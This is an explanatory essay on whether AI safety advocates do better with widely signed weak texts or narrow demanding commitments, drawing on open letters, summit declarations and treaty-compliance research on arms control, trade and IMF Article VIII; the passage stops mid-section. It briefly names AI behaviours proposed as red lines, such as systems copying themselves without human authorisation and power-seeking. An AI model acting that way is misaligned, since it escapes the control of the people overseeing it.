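# Wide Support for Weak AI Safety Texts, or Fewer and Stronger Commitments? The Choice Facing Advocates

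## The two strategies and the texts at issue

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Researchers, charities and officials in the field put much of their effort into texts such as open letters, declarations, company promises and draft treaties, but they disagree about what kind of text to pursue. Some want wording mild enough for nearly everyone to sign, and hope to tighten it or hold the signatories to it later. Others would rather have a few signatories accept a demanding commitment, because they think wide support cannot make up for a promise that changes nothing.

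Two open letters show the choice. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the industry and its research community. Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

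Several of these people had not signed another letter two months earlier, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked laboratories to pause training models more advanced than GPT-4. Altman complained that the earlier letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune (2023) noted that the new 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it dropped the call for a pause.

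The Future of Life Institute also published the second letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories include the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By mid-2026, the letter had 71,390 signatures.

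The company heads did not sign. Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* listed Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among those who did not. Nolan (2025) noted in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are all pursuing superintelligence. Their leaders probably did not sign because they would have been asking governments to outlaw their own plans.

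Breadth is the number of relevant actors (states, companies or individuals) who endorse a text. Depth is how much a commitment requires its signatories to change what they would otherwise have done. Entrapment occurs when an actor endorses a principle for show and later comes under pressure to act on it, because openly contradicting it would now harm the actor.

The word "relevant" matters because the 2025 letter has about two hundred times as many signatures as the 2023 one, but a ban on superintelligence would fall on a handful of companies, and far more of their chief executives signed the earlier letter. Depth also varies with the signatory, since a ban would require Altman to abandon a goal of his company but would not require Prince Harry to change anything he does. Even supporters differ on how much they are asking for. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists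 Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

Entrapment has been tried at least once, on a small scale. In an online essay, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, an advocate cited public remarks in which Musk and Hassabis said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei wished for more time. The advocate argued that these remarks were close to what the statement says, so the three should sign it and their employees should press them to.

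### Who signs, and who can strike out a phrase

Individuals sign open letters in their own names, so Altman's signature in 2023 put no obligation on OpenAI. Governments sign summit declarations at the close of international meetings without taking on legal duties. Companies make voluntary promises, sometimes at the same meetings. At the Seoul AI summit of 2024, 27 countries and the European Union backed a ministerial statement on risk thresholds, while 20 technology organisations signed a separate set of safety commitments. Treaties are mainly between states and bind those that ratify them. A text's legal force does not determine its depth, since a state may ratify a treaty that describes what it already does, and a company may volunteer to do something expensive.

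The way people draft a text limits what they can put in it. People who write an open letter usually draft it first and look for signatories afterwards. Someone who dislikes a clause does not sign, and the clause stays in. When diplomats work by consensus, however, the chair circulates a draft, the delegations go through it, and it passes only if nobody objects. A delegation that dislikes a phrase can withhold its consent until the others remove the phrase, without having to win an argument. The others must then choose between a text without the phrase and no text.

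Suppose participant *i* will accept any demand up to a level *d*ᵢ. A consensus text can then demand no more than the smallest *d*ᵢ among the participants, and adding a participant can lower that minimum but not raise it. An open letter that makes a demand *d* can attract everyone whose *d*ᵢ is at least *d*, so the drafters lose only one signature if one person is hostile. This model leaves out bargaining, in which delegations trade favours and shame each other. It also treats each *d*ᵢ as fixed, whereas people who believe in entrapment expect it to rise once a participant has signed.

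The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva are an example. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed opening negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. After a week the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, and said that most countries supported work towards a treaty. Even if that is true, a majority could not open negotiations under the consensus rule.

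### Narrow does not imply deep

A text can have few signatories and still be weak, as the record of military AI summits suggests. In 2023 and 2024 about 60 nations, including the United States, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and both the United States and China declined, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The new text was more concrete, and an adviser to the process said that this put some governments off. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, so the extra content may explain only part of the drop. The new text was still non-binding, and signatories agreed to share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

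In a similar case in September 2026, executives of leading AI and technology firms signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The group was small, and the firms kept the main responsibility for policing.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Extinction-risk statement (2023); military "blueprint for action" (2023–24) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997); Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) |
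| Narrow | Military AI principles (2026); White House accord (2026) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997), without the largest military powers; a halt to AI development that the United States and China begin between them (proposed) |

The placements are rough, and those in the two shallow cells are based on what the texts ask for, because nobody can yet measure what the 2026 signatories will do differently. The upper right-hand cell holds no AI text. Everybody wants to reach it, but they disagree about whether to move along the top row, by adding depth to a text that already has the signatures, or up the right-hand column, by adding members to a text that already requires signatories to give something up.

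### What the advocates want

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the most ambitious attempt to combine wide support with strong commitments. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. A red line here means a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Such bans might cover giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

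More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the protest group PauseAI. These unlikely allies could sign the same text partly because the organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

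Their case for red lines over other policies is that rival states could accept them. Red lines are, in the organisers' words, the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, because even enemies share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to join treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. (The same phrase turned up in reports of the Geneva talks, as an explanation of why they produced so little.)

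How much a red line would require depends on wording that does not exist yet. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's policy site, supporters of the campaign write that a line must be exact enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it. Self-replication might meet that standard, since it involves identifiable actions, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define. They add that developers should have to prove compliance in advance, and that the makers of many current language models "probably" could not. If read strictly, a prohibition that sounds uncontroversial might therefore keep a good part of today's products off the market. The campaign has broad support for the principle, but has put off the argument about how strict the lines should be until the drafting.

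Advocates of a halt want to have that argument now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to be lethal if it is built with anything like present methods. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. They concede that the political will is missing and offer the draft as an end goal, with stages leading up to it. They also cite both open letters as evidence that concern is widespread, so the weak one-sentence warning has been of some use to people who want a strong text.

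A third group thinks it is too early to push for either kind of agreement. It argues that far-reaching limits will become possible only once political elites, and probably the public, in Washington or Beijing are badly worried about extreme risks. Until then, it thinks advocates do better to develop ways of monitoring computing power, write proposals and wait for an opening. More people agree about the dangers than about any remedy, which is another reason to talk about the dangers first. The weakness of this position is that openings may be short and that open letters help make elites worry.

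Company leaders have proposed their own versions of these strategies. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described how the body's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules, a small-scale example of the breadth strategy. Two weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory testing from the start.

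Staff of the leading laboratories went further in one respect on 28 July 2026, when they asked the US government, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. None of them committed to slowing development, but they did request a means of doing so, whereas the 2023 statement only named a danger, and a senior figure at Meta has now joined them.

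Believers in entrapment would expect this kind of progression, but it is weak evidence for their view. AI systems became far more capable in the intervening three years, and people who had simply grown more alarmed would have signed the same thing. Also, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories signed anonymously, so no one can hold them to their words.

### The red-lines deadline

By late November 2026, about five weeks before the red-lines campaigners' deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaigners wanted. The closest text was "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want mandatory testing before deployment and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards,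 enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds and was not signed by the United States, China, Britain or France.

The campaign's organisers had also described a more modest outcome for 2026, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. A request to explore an institution also falls short of both. On 24 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His new deadline is almost eleven months after the campaign's, and he leaves office at the end of December.

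One explanation for the delay is that the most important states have not agreed with each other. The Russian daily Kommersant, in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* [Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress] (2026), cited the research project AI100's view that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. If so, the 22 leaders have built wide support among the wrong states. Their supporters can reply that the statement is two months old and still open for signature.

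### The two arguments, step by step

Neither strategy usually comes with its assumptions written out. The case for wide support runs roughly as follows.

1. More of the relevant actors will sign a text that asks little, including some whose conduct matters most.
2. A public signature changes what voters, employees, courts and other governments expect of the signatory, so that open contradiction becomes costly.
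3. Advocates can use that cost to obtain stronger commitments later, by entrapment or by revising the text.
4. In the meantime the weak text does not reduce support for stronger rules.
5. The tightening comes soon enough to prevent the harm.
6. Therefore effort spent on broad, weak texts reduces risk more than the same effort spent on demands that few will accept.

The case for fewer and stronger commitments starts from what signatories do.

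1. A commitment reduces risk only if it makes somebody act differently.
2. Drafters who want more signatories must ask less of each, so the texts that nearly everyone signs change little.
3. Weak promises seldom harden, because signatories can reinterpret vague wording or drop the promise at small cost.
4. Weak texts make the problem look handled, and so draw support away from stronger rules. This loss of support is called displacement.
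5. A small group that accepts demanding terms either covers enough of the dangerous activity by itself or can bring in the rest before outsiders make up the difference.
6. Therefore effort spent on a few deep commitments reduces risk more than the same effort spent on collecting signatures.

An advocate can sign both kinds of text. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the red-lines call. The two strategies conflict when campaigning organisations must divide limited staff, money and access to ministers between them, and when negotiators must decide whether to drop the only clause that would have changed anything in order to gain another important signature.

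## What makes a commitment deep, and why high compliance can mislead

Both arguments depend on a comparison with what signatories would have done if they had never signed, which nobody can observe. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether a commitment reduced a risk. The definition of depth as a departure from what states would otherwise have done comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The paper is about treaties that oblige states to do less of something collectively harmful, such as polluting or putting tariffs on imports. The depth of such a treaty is the difference between the level it allows and the level states would otherwise have reached.

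That second level is always an estimate, and Downs and colleagues suggest basing it on either the situation on the day of signing or the recent trend, carried forward. The choice makes a large difference when behaviour is changing fast. Suppose AI developers agreed never to use more computing power on a model than the largest training run so far. They would give up nothing compared with the day of signing, but if each generation of models had been using several times more computing power than the last, they would give up every later generation compared with that trend. A falling trend has the opposite effect, since a promise to cut something by a tenth is shallow if it was about to fall by a fifth anyway.

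The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements of this shallow kind in the 1970s. The first froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. The second, SALT II, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers but let the number of missiles with several independently targeted warheads rise by 40% by 1985. Including the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, the two arsenals could grow by 50% to 70%. An arms-control scholar quoted by Downs and colleagues found the limits remarkably compatible with what both sides already planned to build.

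Depth here describes what an agreement requires, whether or not anyone complies, so a deep treaty can fail completely. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues use the word more broadly in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* Their dimensions of depth include how specific the obligations are and whether there is monitoring and enforcement. The narrower definition is more useful here because one disputed question is whether demanding obligations need enforcement, and counting enforcement as part of depth would settle that question in advance.

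### Legal force and exact wording

People often call a text "strong" because it is legally binding or because it states exactly who must do what by when, so that others can recognise a breach. International lawyers call these two properties obligation and precision. They add a third, delegation, which means giving a court or other outside body the authority to interpret the rules and settle disputes. Hard law has all three to a high degree, while soft law is weak in at least one.

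A commitment's legal force, exact wording and delegation do not determine its depth, which is how much a signatory has to change. A text can be binding or non-binding, precise or vague, and deep or shallow, in any combination.

| | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, precise | Rule that oil tankers carry separate ballast tanks (1978) | SALT freeze on missile launchers (1972) |
| Binding, vague | Right to complain of any measure that takes away an expected trade benefit (GATT, 1947) | UN climate convention (1992), which set no binding emission targets |
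| Voluntary, precise | Basel accord on bank capital (1988), for banks that held less than it asked | A developer's promise to publish test results that it already publishes (hypothetical) |
| Voluntary, vague | Human-rights passages of the Helsinki Final Act (1975), for communist governments | Military AI principles (2026) |

The Basel accord had no legal force, but it set a minimum for a bank's capital, 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and a bank below that minimum had to raise money or lend less. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a member could by contrast complain about a measure that broke no written rule, provided the measure removed a benefit the member could have expected.

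Governments often choose soft law on purpose because they can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty, and adjust it more easily when nobody knows how a technology will develop, as with AI. Legal force may even make a commitment shallower, because a government that expects a court or a rival to hold it to the wording has a reason to insist on wording it already satisfies. Campaigners who ask for a treaty and get one may therefore find that it requires little that governments weren't already doing.

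### The managerial view

Most states keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes used this record to argue that governments and scholars worry too much about punishment. They thought that a state that fails to comply has seldom set out to cheat. More often the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the money and officials to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed in ways its government cannot control.

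On this view, a lapse is a problem for the parties to solve together. They can clarify the wording, pay for technical help, improve how they settle disputes and make each other's conduct easier to see. That visibility discourages even deliberate cheating, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less. Sanctions are expensive and can set off rounds of retaliation. In practice, only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work mainly against weak countries, which makes their legitimacy doubtful.

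Other scholars joined in, and their critics called them the managerial school. Downs later summarised their position in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* as the view that formal enforcement provisions hardly matter. If they were right, advocates of broad AI texts could first gather signatures for a mild text without penalties and then tighten it, relying on consultation and shared information to keep signatories compliant.

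### Orchestras and tariffs

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion the managerial school drew from it. They explained why using a story about school orchestras. A school-board member who has cut the music budget wants to know whether the cuts did any harm, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its funding, and counts the wrong notes. The two sets of orchestras make about equally few, although hers have lost three quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music because they had less time to practise.

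States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. Most existing treaties are therefore ones that their members can keep without much trouble, and we cannot infer from high compliance with them how states would behave under harder ones.

To show what harder commitments would need, Downs and colleagues built a model of two governments that tax each other's exports. Each gains from its own tariff, whatever the other does, partly because protected industries reward politicians for it. But both would be better off if both tariffs came down, a situation known as a prisoners' dilemma. Without a treaty, both tariffs are 100%. A treaty cuts both by the same percentage, and if one side cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a number of periods.

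Call the size of the cut *x*. Let *B*(*x*) be what a government gains in each period when both sides keep to the treaty, and *T*(*x*) the extra it can gain in a single period by cheating while the other side complies. A benefit one period away is worth only *δ* times as much as a benefit today. If the punishment begins in the period after the offence and lasts *n* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

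*T*(*x*) ≤ *B*(*x*) × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ).

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor *δ* at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. A violator punished for two periods then loses about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. If the punishment never ends, the violator loses 19 times that benefit, which is the most it can lose from any suspension of the treaty.

In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds only if cheating would be punished for two periods. The punishment needed gets rapidly longer as the cuts get larger, and at a cut of 37.19% even a permanent return to the old tariffs is only just enough to deter cheating. Both governments might want a larger cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

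The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Before the treaty, each government has chosen the tariff that suits it best, so a very small cut does it almost no harm, but each further cut does more. In the version of the model in Downs and colleagues' appendix, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, while the benefit of the other side's cut rises only about in proportion to its size. Doubling the cut therefore quadruples the temptation and at best roughly doubles the benefit.

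The 37.19% figure comes from payoffs the modellers chose and does not describe any real tariff. Regardless of that figure, deeper agreements need heavier punishment when each party gains by cheating. The punishment has to outweigh what the cheat stood to gain, however much or little the cheating harmed others. Governments can punish cheating without a court, by retaliating on their own or linking one dispute to another.

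Some agreements do not have this structure. Once companies share a format for reporting AI accidents, for example, each gains little by using a different one, so the format needs no penalties. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would lose its force if most international problems were of this kind, and that nobody can measure governments' preferences well enough to find out. A halt to training large models looks more like the tariff case, because a developer that carried on while its rivals stopped would gain a lead. The managerial school's record of success with agreements like the reporting format would be a poor guide to agreements like a halt.

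### What treaties on arms, trade and oil suggest

Downs and colleagues could not observe preferences, so they looked for a pattern that the two theories predict differently. If enforcement is irrelevant, many treaties should demand large changes but have few provisions for punishing violations. If enforcement matters, such treaties should be rare, or their members should break them often.

Arms control mostly fitted the second prediction. The United States made many arms agreements after 1945 without strong means of enforcing them, and several, like those from SALT, required little. The treaties from the end of the Cold War fitted less well. One abolished intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty, START, cut delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues were inclined to count these as deep treaties with weak enforcement,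 but they doubted the baseline, because the usual estimate of what would have happened without the treaties was based on the conduct of a Soviet system that had since collapsed. They also doubted that the early Montreal Protocol had required much. This reasoning is risky because a critic could explain away any deep treaty that worked by disputing its baseline.

Trade provided a better test, since its rules had become stricter over time within a single institution. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s removed many of the worst trade barriers and made enforcement much tougher. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a panel's verdict, and the members had authorised sanctions only once. Under the WTO's rules, a verdict stands unless every member rejects it, and the winner can retaliate automatically if the loser neither stops the practice nor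 provides compensation. Downs and colleagues thought that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts in barriers without this protection against cheating. The cuts and the tougher enforcement did come together, but that does not prove that the enforcement made the cuts possible.

Both camps cited oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 an international rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Compliance was poor, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so tankers no longer had to pump oily water overboard. The tanks cost money and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner installed them.

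The managerial school credited this to good design, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a spill in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, because ports needed a visible requirement to know which ships to detain, and owners would have had good reason to avoid the expense of the tanks if they had not faced detention. The case also counts against the view that high compliance always means shallow rules, because the owners did something expensive that they would not otherwise have done.

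When states broke deep treaties, they often did so deliberately. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited warships. The American and Japanese navies both understood the text and had competent shipbuilders, but the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

Downs and colleagues conceded that, in their view, new technology and changes in prices and ideas had produced more international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They set these causes aside because governments know little about how to bring them about. AI safety researchers do have some influence over the technology, since cheaper ways of testing or controlling a model would make a promise easier to keep and less tempting to break.

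### One state in a hundred

The orchestra problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when most signatories would have complied with the text anyway. The effect can be large. In an invented example, 60 of 100 states already comply with a new text. Fifty-five of those 60 sign, along with five of the other 40, and one of those five changes its behaviour as a result.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
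|---|---|---|
| Behaved as asked all along | 55 | 5 |
| Changed after signing | 1 | 0 |
| Still behaves otherwise | 4 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Of the 60 signatories, 56 (93%) now comply with the text. Of the 40 other states, five (12.5%) also meet its terms. A supporter could accurately report that signatories are more than seven times as likely to meet them. But the text has raised the number of states that do so only from 60 to 61, because 92% of the signatories would have met its terms without it.

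Now suppose the drafters had written a more demanding text, and only ten states had signed it, all from the 40 that behaved badly. If six of the ten then changed their behaviour, compliance would be 60%, and journalists would write about the four that broke their word. But the text would have changed six times as many states as the first one did. An organisation that judged its campaigns by signatures and compliance would still choose the first text.

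### Does signing change what states do?

Data show only what happened, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the commitment. The best-known attempt concerns Article VIII of the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts it promises to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments abroad, such as import bills and interest. Members can take decades to accept, and Simmons (2000) estimates in *International Law and State Behavior* that half had not done so 31 years after joining. The commitment is legally binding and permanent, but governments still break it. The Dominican Republic, for example, restricted payments every year from 1967 to 1997, although it had accepted the obligation throughout.

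The IMF rarely punishes governments that violate Article VIII. Simmons argued that markets enforce the commitment instead. By accepting Article VIII, a government tells investors and traders that it means to keep payments open, and it gives them an exact standard by which to judge it. IMF staff regularly review its policies. If it then imposes restrictions, investors have reason to distrust its other promises too, so a committed government tries harder to avoid restrictions.

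In data on up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, while other countries did so in 76%. Part of this 50-point gap arises because richer, steadier economies are more willing to commit and have less need for restrictions. After allowing for such economic conditions, Simmons estimated that the commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

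Her estimate is still open to doubt because the data include no measure of governments' beliefs, and a government that has come to believe in open markets will both lift its restrictions and accept Article VIII. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) compared this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy do not, the difference in health between them afterwards reveals little about the drug.

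She first looked at what countries did before they signed. About four years ahead of signature, the share with restrictions began to drop sharply, from 70% to 31%. Countries in those last four years behaved much like those that had already signed. About two years after signature, restrictions became somewhat more common again. Countries that would eventually sign also restricted less than those that never would, even long before they signed. This fitted the IMF's practice of persuading a member to lift its restrictions first and suggesting the legal commitment afterwards.

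Von Stein then used a statistical model with separate equations for the decision to sign, the later conduct of signatories, and the later conduct of non-signatories. It allowed unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on conduct, and among signatories the correlation was strong. After accounting for this correlation, she found that the commitment still lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had opened its payments, but had almost no effect after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the standard method to selection.

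She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. Becoming a signatory takes political effort that governments with no intention of complying will not make, so investors can learn something from a signature even if it doesn't constrain the government that signed.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that one that constrains should also screen, because a government that expects to be penalised for breaking a commitment will be more reluctant to make it. Good behaviour before signing might even be an effect of the treaty, if a government improves its policy so that it can commit. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, since governments so concerned about their reputations would hardly relax their policies after signing.

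Simmons and Hopkins also found a flaw in her model. It included a variable that could equal one only for countries that had already signed, and so predicted signature almost perfectly. They showed that the method has no valid solution with such a variable, even if the software reports one. They then made von Stein's changes to the original analysis one at a time. Most of the drop in the estimate came from how she had allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. When they removed only the correction for selection, her estimates rose by only about four points.

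For their own estimate, the two researchers used matching, which compares each signatory with a country that had not signed but looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 of these, a country signed in the fifth year. Another 1,634 were available for comparison, but most were unsuitable because the countries in them had almost no chance of signing. The researchers required an exact match on how often a country had restricted payments in the previous four years and a close match on its estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they included openness to foreign capital, membership of GATT or the WTO, and democracy. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

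This is close to what Simmons found in 2000, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the interval for the year of signature includes zero. About a third of the signings were dropped because they had no match. In the sample for which Simmons and Hopkins give figures, the matched signatories had barely cut their restrictions before signing (from 70.5% to 65.9%), unlike the typical signatory in von Stein's data. They may have been the countries whose behavior the commitment could change most. Simmons and Hopkins also acknowledged that matching cannot correct for unmeasured factors.

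A later study by Warren and co-authors, who also used matching, found that compliance depends partly on whether a country's government shifts to the left or right, and that the effect of signing also depends on circumstances. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single figure for Article VIII's effect.

On balance, the critics showed that von Stein's model could not support the conclusions she drew from it, but her observation that behaviour changed well before signature still holds. The commitment probably did constrain some governments, but even on the higher estimates it accounts for only about half of the raw gap between signatories and non-signatories.

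### What a signature on a weak AI text can show

Article VIII is a hard case for sceptics because it has features that AI declarations lack. It sets an exact standard and creates a permanent legal duty. An institution inspects the signatories, and outsiders with money at stake react when a signatory breaks the commitment. If researchers still argue about whether signing it changes behaviour, there is no reason to assume that signing a summit declaration with none of these features does.

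Such a declaration is also a poor screen, because careless actors can sign it as easily as careful ones. Article VIII could sort governments because the IMF held back from accepting it those that had not yet lifted their restrictions on payments. Nobody checked the laboratories of the people who signed the extinction statement, or asked the governments that endorsed the military "blueprint for action" to change anything first. A signature shows that the signatory was willing to support the text publicly. That can still be worth knowing, for instance when the head of a company admits in public that its product might be catastrophic.

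A refusal is sometimes more informative than a signature. When someone who signed one text declines a similar one, the difference between the two is a clue to what that signatory would find burdensome. Altman signed a sentence about extinction but rejected a pause, and the rejection is better evidence of what would burden OpenAI than his signature is. Refusals can also have other causes, as the diplomatic quarrels around the 2026 military summit showed, so they need to be interpreted with the same care.

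Suppose a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and then does so. Before crediting the promise, an observer should find out whether the developer was already running the same tests. The date of signature is not always the right dividing line, because a company may have started testing so that it could sign, as Simmons and Hopkins suspected governments had done with their currency rules. The methods used on Article VIII will not help much. Simmons and Hopkins could not match every signatory even with 1,634 windows to choose from, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, most of which make similar promises at about the same time.

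The remaining evidence of a commitment's depth comes from particular decisions. Keeping a promise to test proves little about a company when testing is easy and rivals are far behind. It is stronger evidence if the company gets an alarming test result a week before a launch and delays, even though a competitor is about to release first, and its internal records mention the promise. Outsiders can recognise such a case only if the text specifies which test to run, what result requires a delay and how long the delay must last. Weak texts usually omit these details.

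## Whether adding signatories weakens a text

Drafters often leave out a required test or a deadline because a signatory they want would refuse it. If this always happens, advocates cannot get wide support and demanding terms in the same document. Political scientists use the term "broader-deeper trade-off" for the claim that the more members an agreement admits, the less it can require of each. Checking this claim for a particular treaty means asking whether some member's duties would have been stricter if another member had stayed out.

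Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who also wrote the compliance study that mentions school orchestras, argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that there is a trade-off between the number of signatories and the strength of an agreement. They used a model of voting to argue that large agreements tend to develop stronger commitments if they start with few members than if they start with many.

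### Eleven states and one limit

In the model, the members of an agreement vote on a single level of restraint that applies to all of them. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. Each state has a limit it wants everyone to observe, ranging from the strictest for state 1 to the most lenient for state 11.

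Under simple majority voting, the members settle on the limit the middle member prefers. If all eleven states join, the middle member is state 6, because six states would vote against anything stricter and six against anything more lenient. If only the five strictest states join, the middle member is state 3 and the limit is much stricter.

Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds rule instead, and diplomats usually adopt AI declarations by consensus. The more votes a decision needs, the closer the limit moves to what the reluctant members want. The table illustrates this with invented totals. Members start without any limit and tighten it in small steps until too few of them want to go further. State 1 prefers a limit of one unit of pollution per state, state 2 a limit of two units, and so on. Any state that has not joined discharges 12 units, so the eleven states discharge 132 units without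 an agreement.

| Votes needed | Limit if all eleven join | Total pollution | Limit if the five strictest join | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | State 6's (6 units) | 66 | State 3's (3 units) | 87 |
| Two thirds | State 8's (8 units) | 88 | State 4's (4 units) | 92 |
| Consensus | State 11's (11 units) | 121 | State 5's (5 units) | 97 |

The smaller agreement is stricter in every row, but under majority voting it leaves more pollution in the water, because six states stay out and keep polluting as before. Under consensus, the smaller agreement does better, because the larger group can agree on hardly anything. Even if the trade-off is real, whether a small agreement is the better choice depends on the voting rule and on how much of the harm the strictest states cause. Here all eleven states would pollute equally without an agreement. If the five strictest had caused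 only a tenth of the pollution, no limit they set for themselves could have removed more than that tenth.

### Why the order of joining matters

In a hypothetical group of 31 states under the two-thirds rule, a change needs 21 votes. If the states are ranked from strictest to most lenient, any limit between those preferred by the 11th and 21st states is stable. Twenty states would prefer a more lenient limit than the 11th state's, and twenty would prefer a stricter limit than the 21st state's, so either change would fall one vote short.

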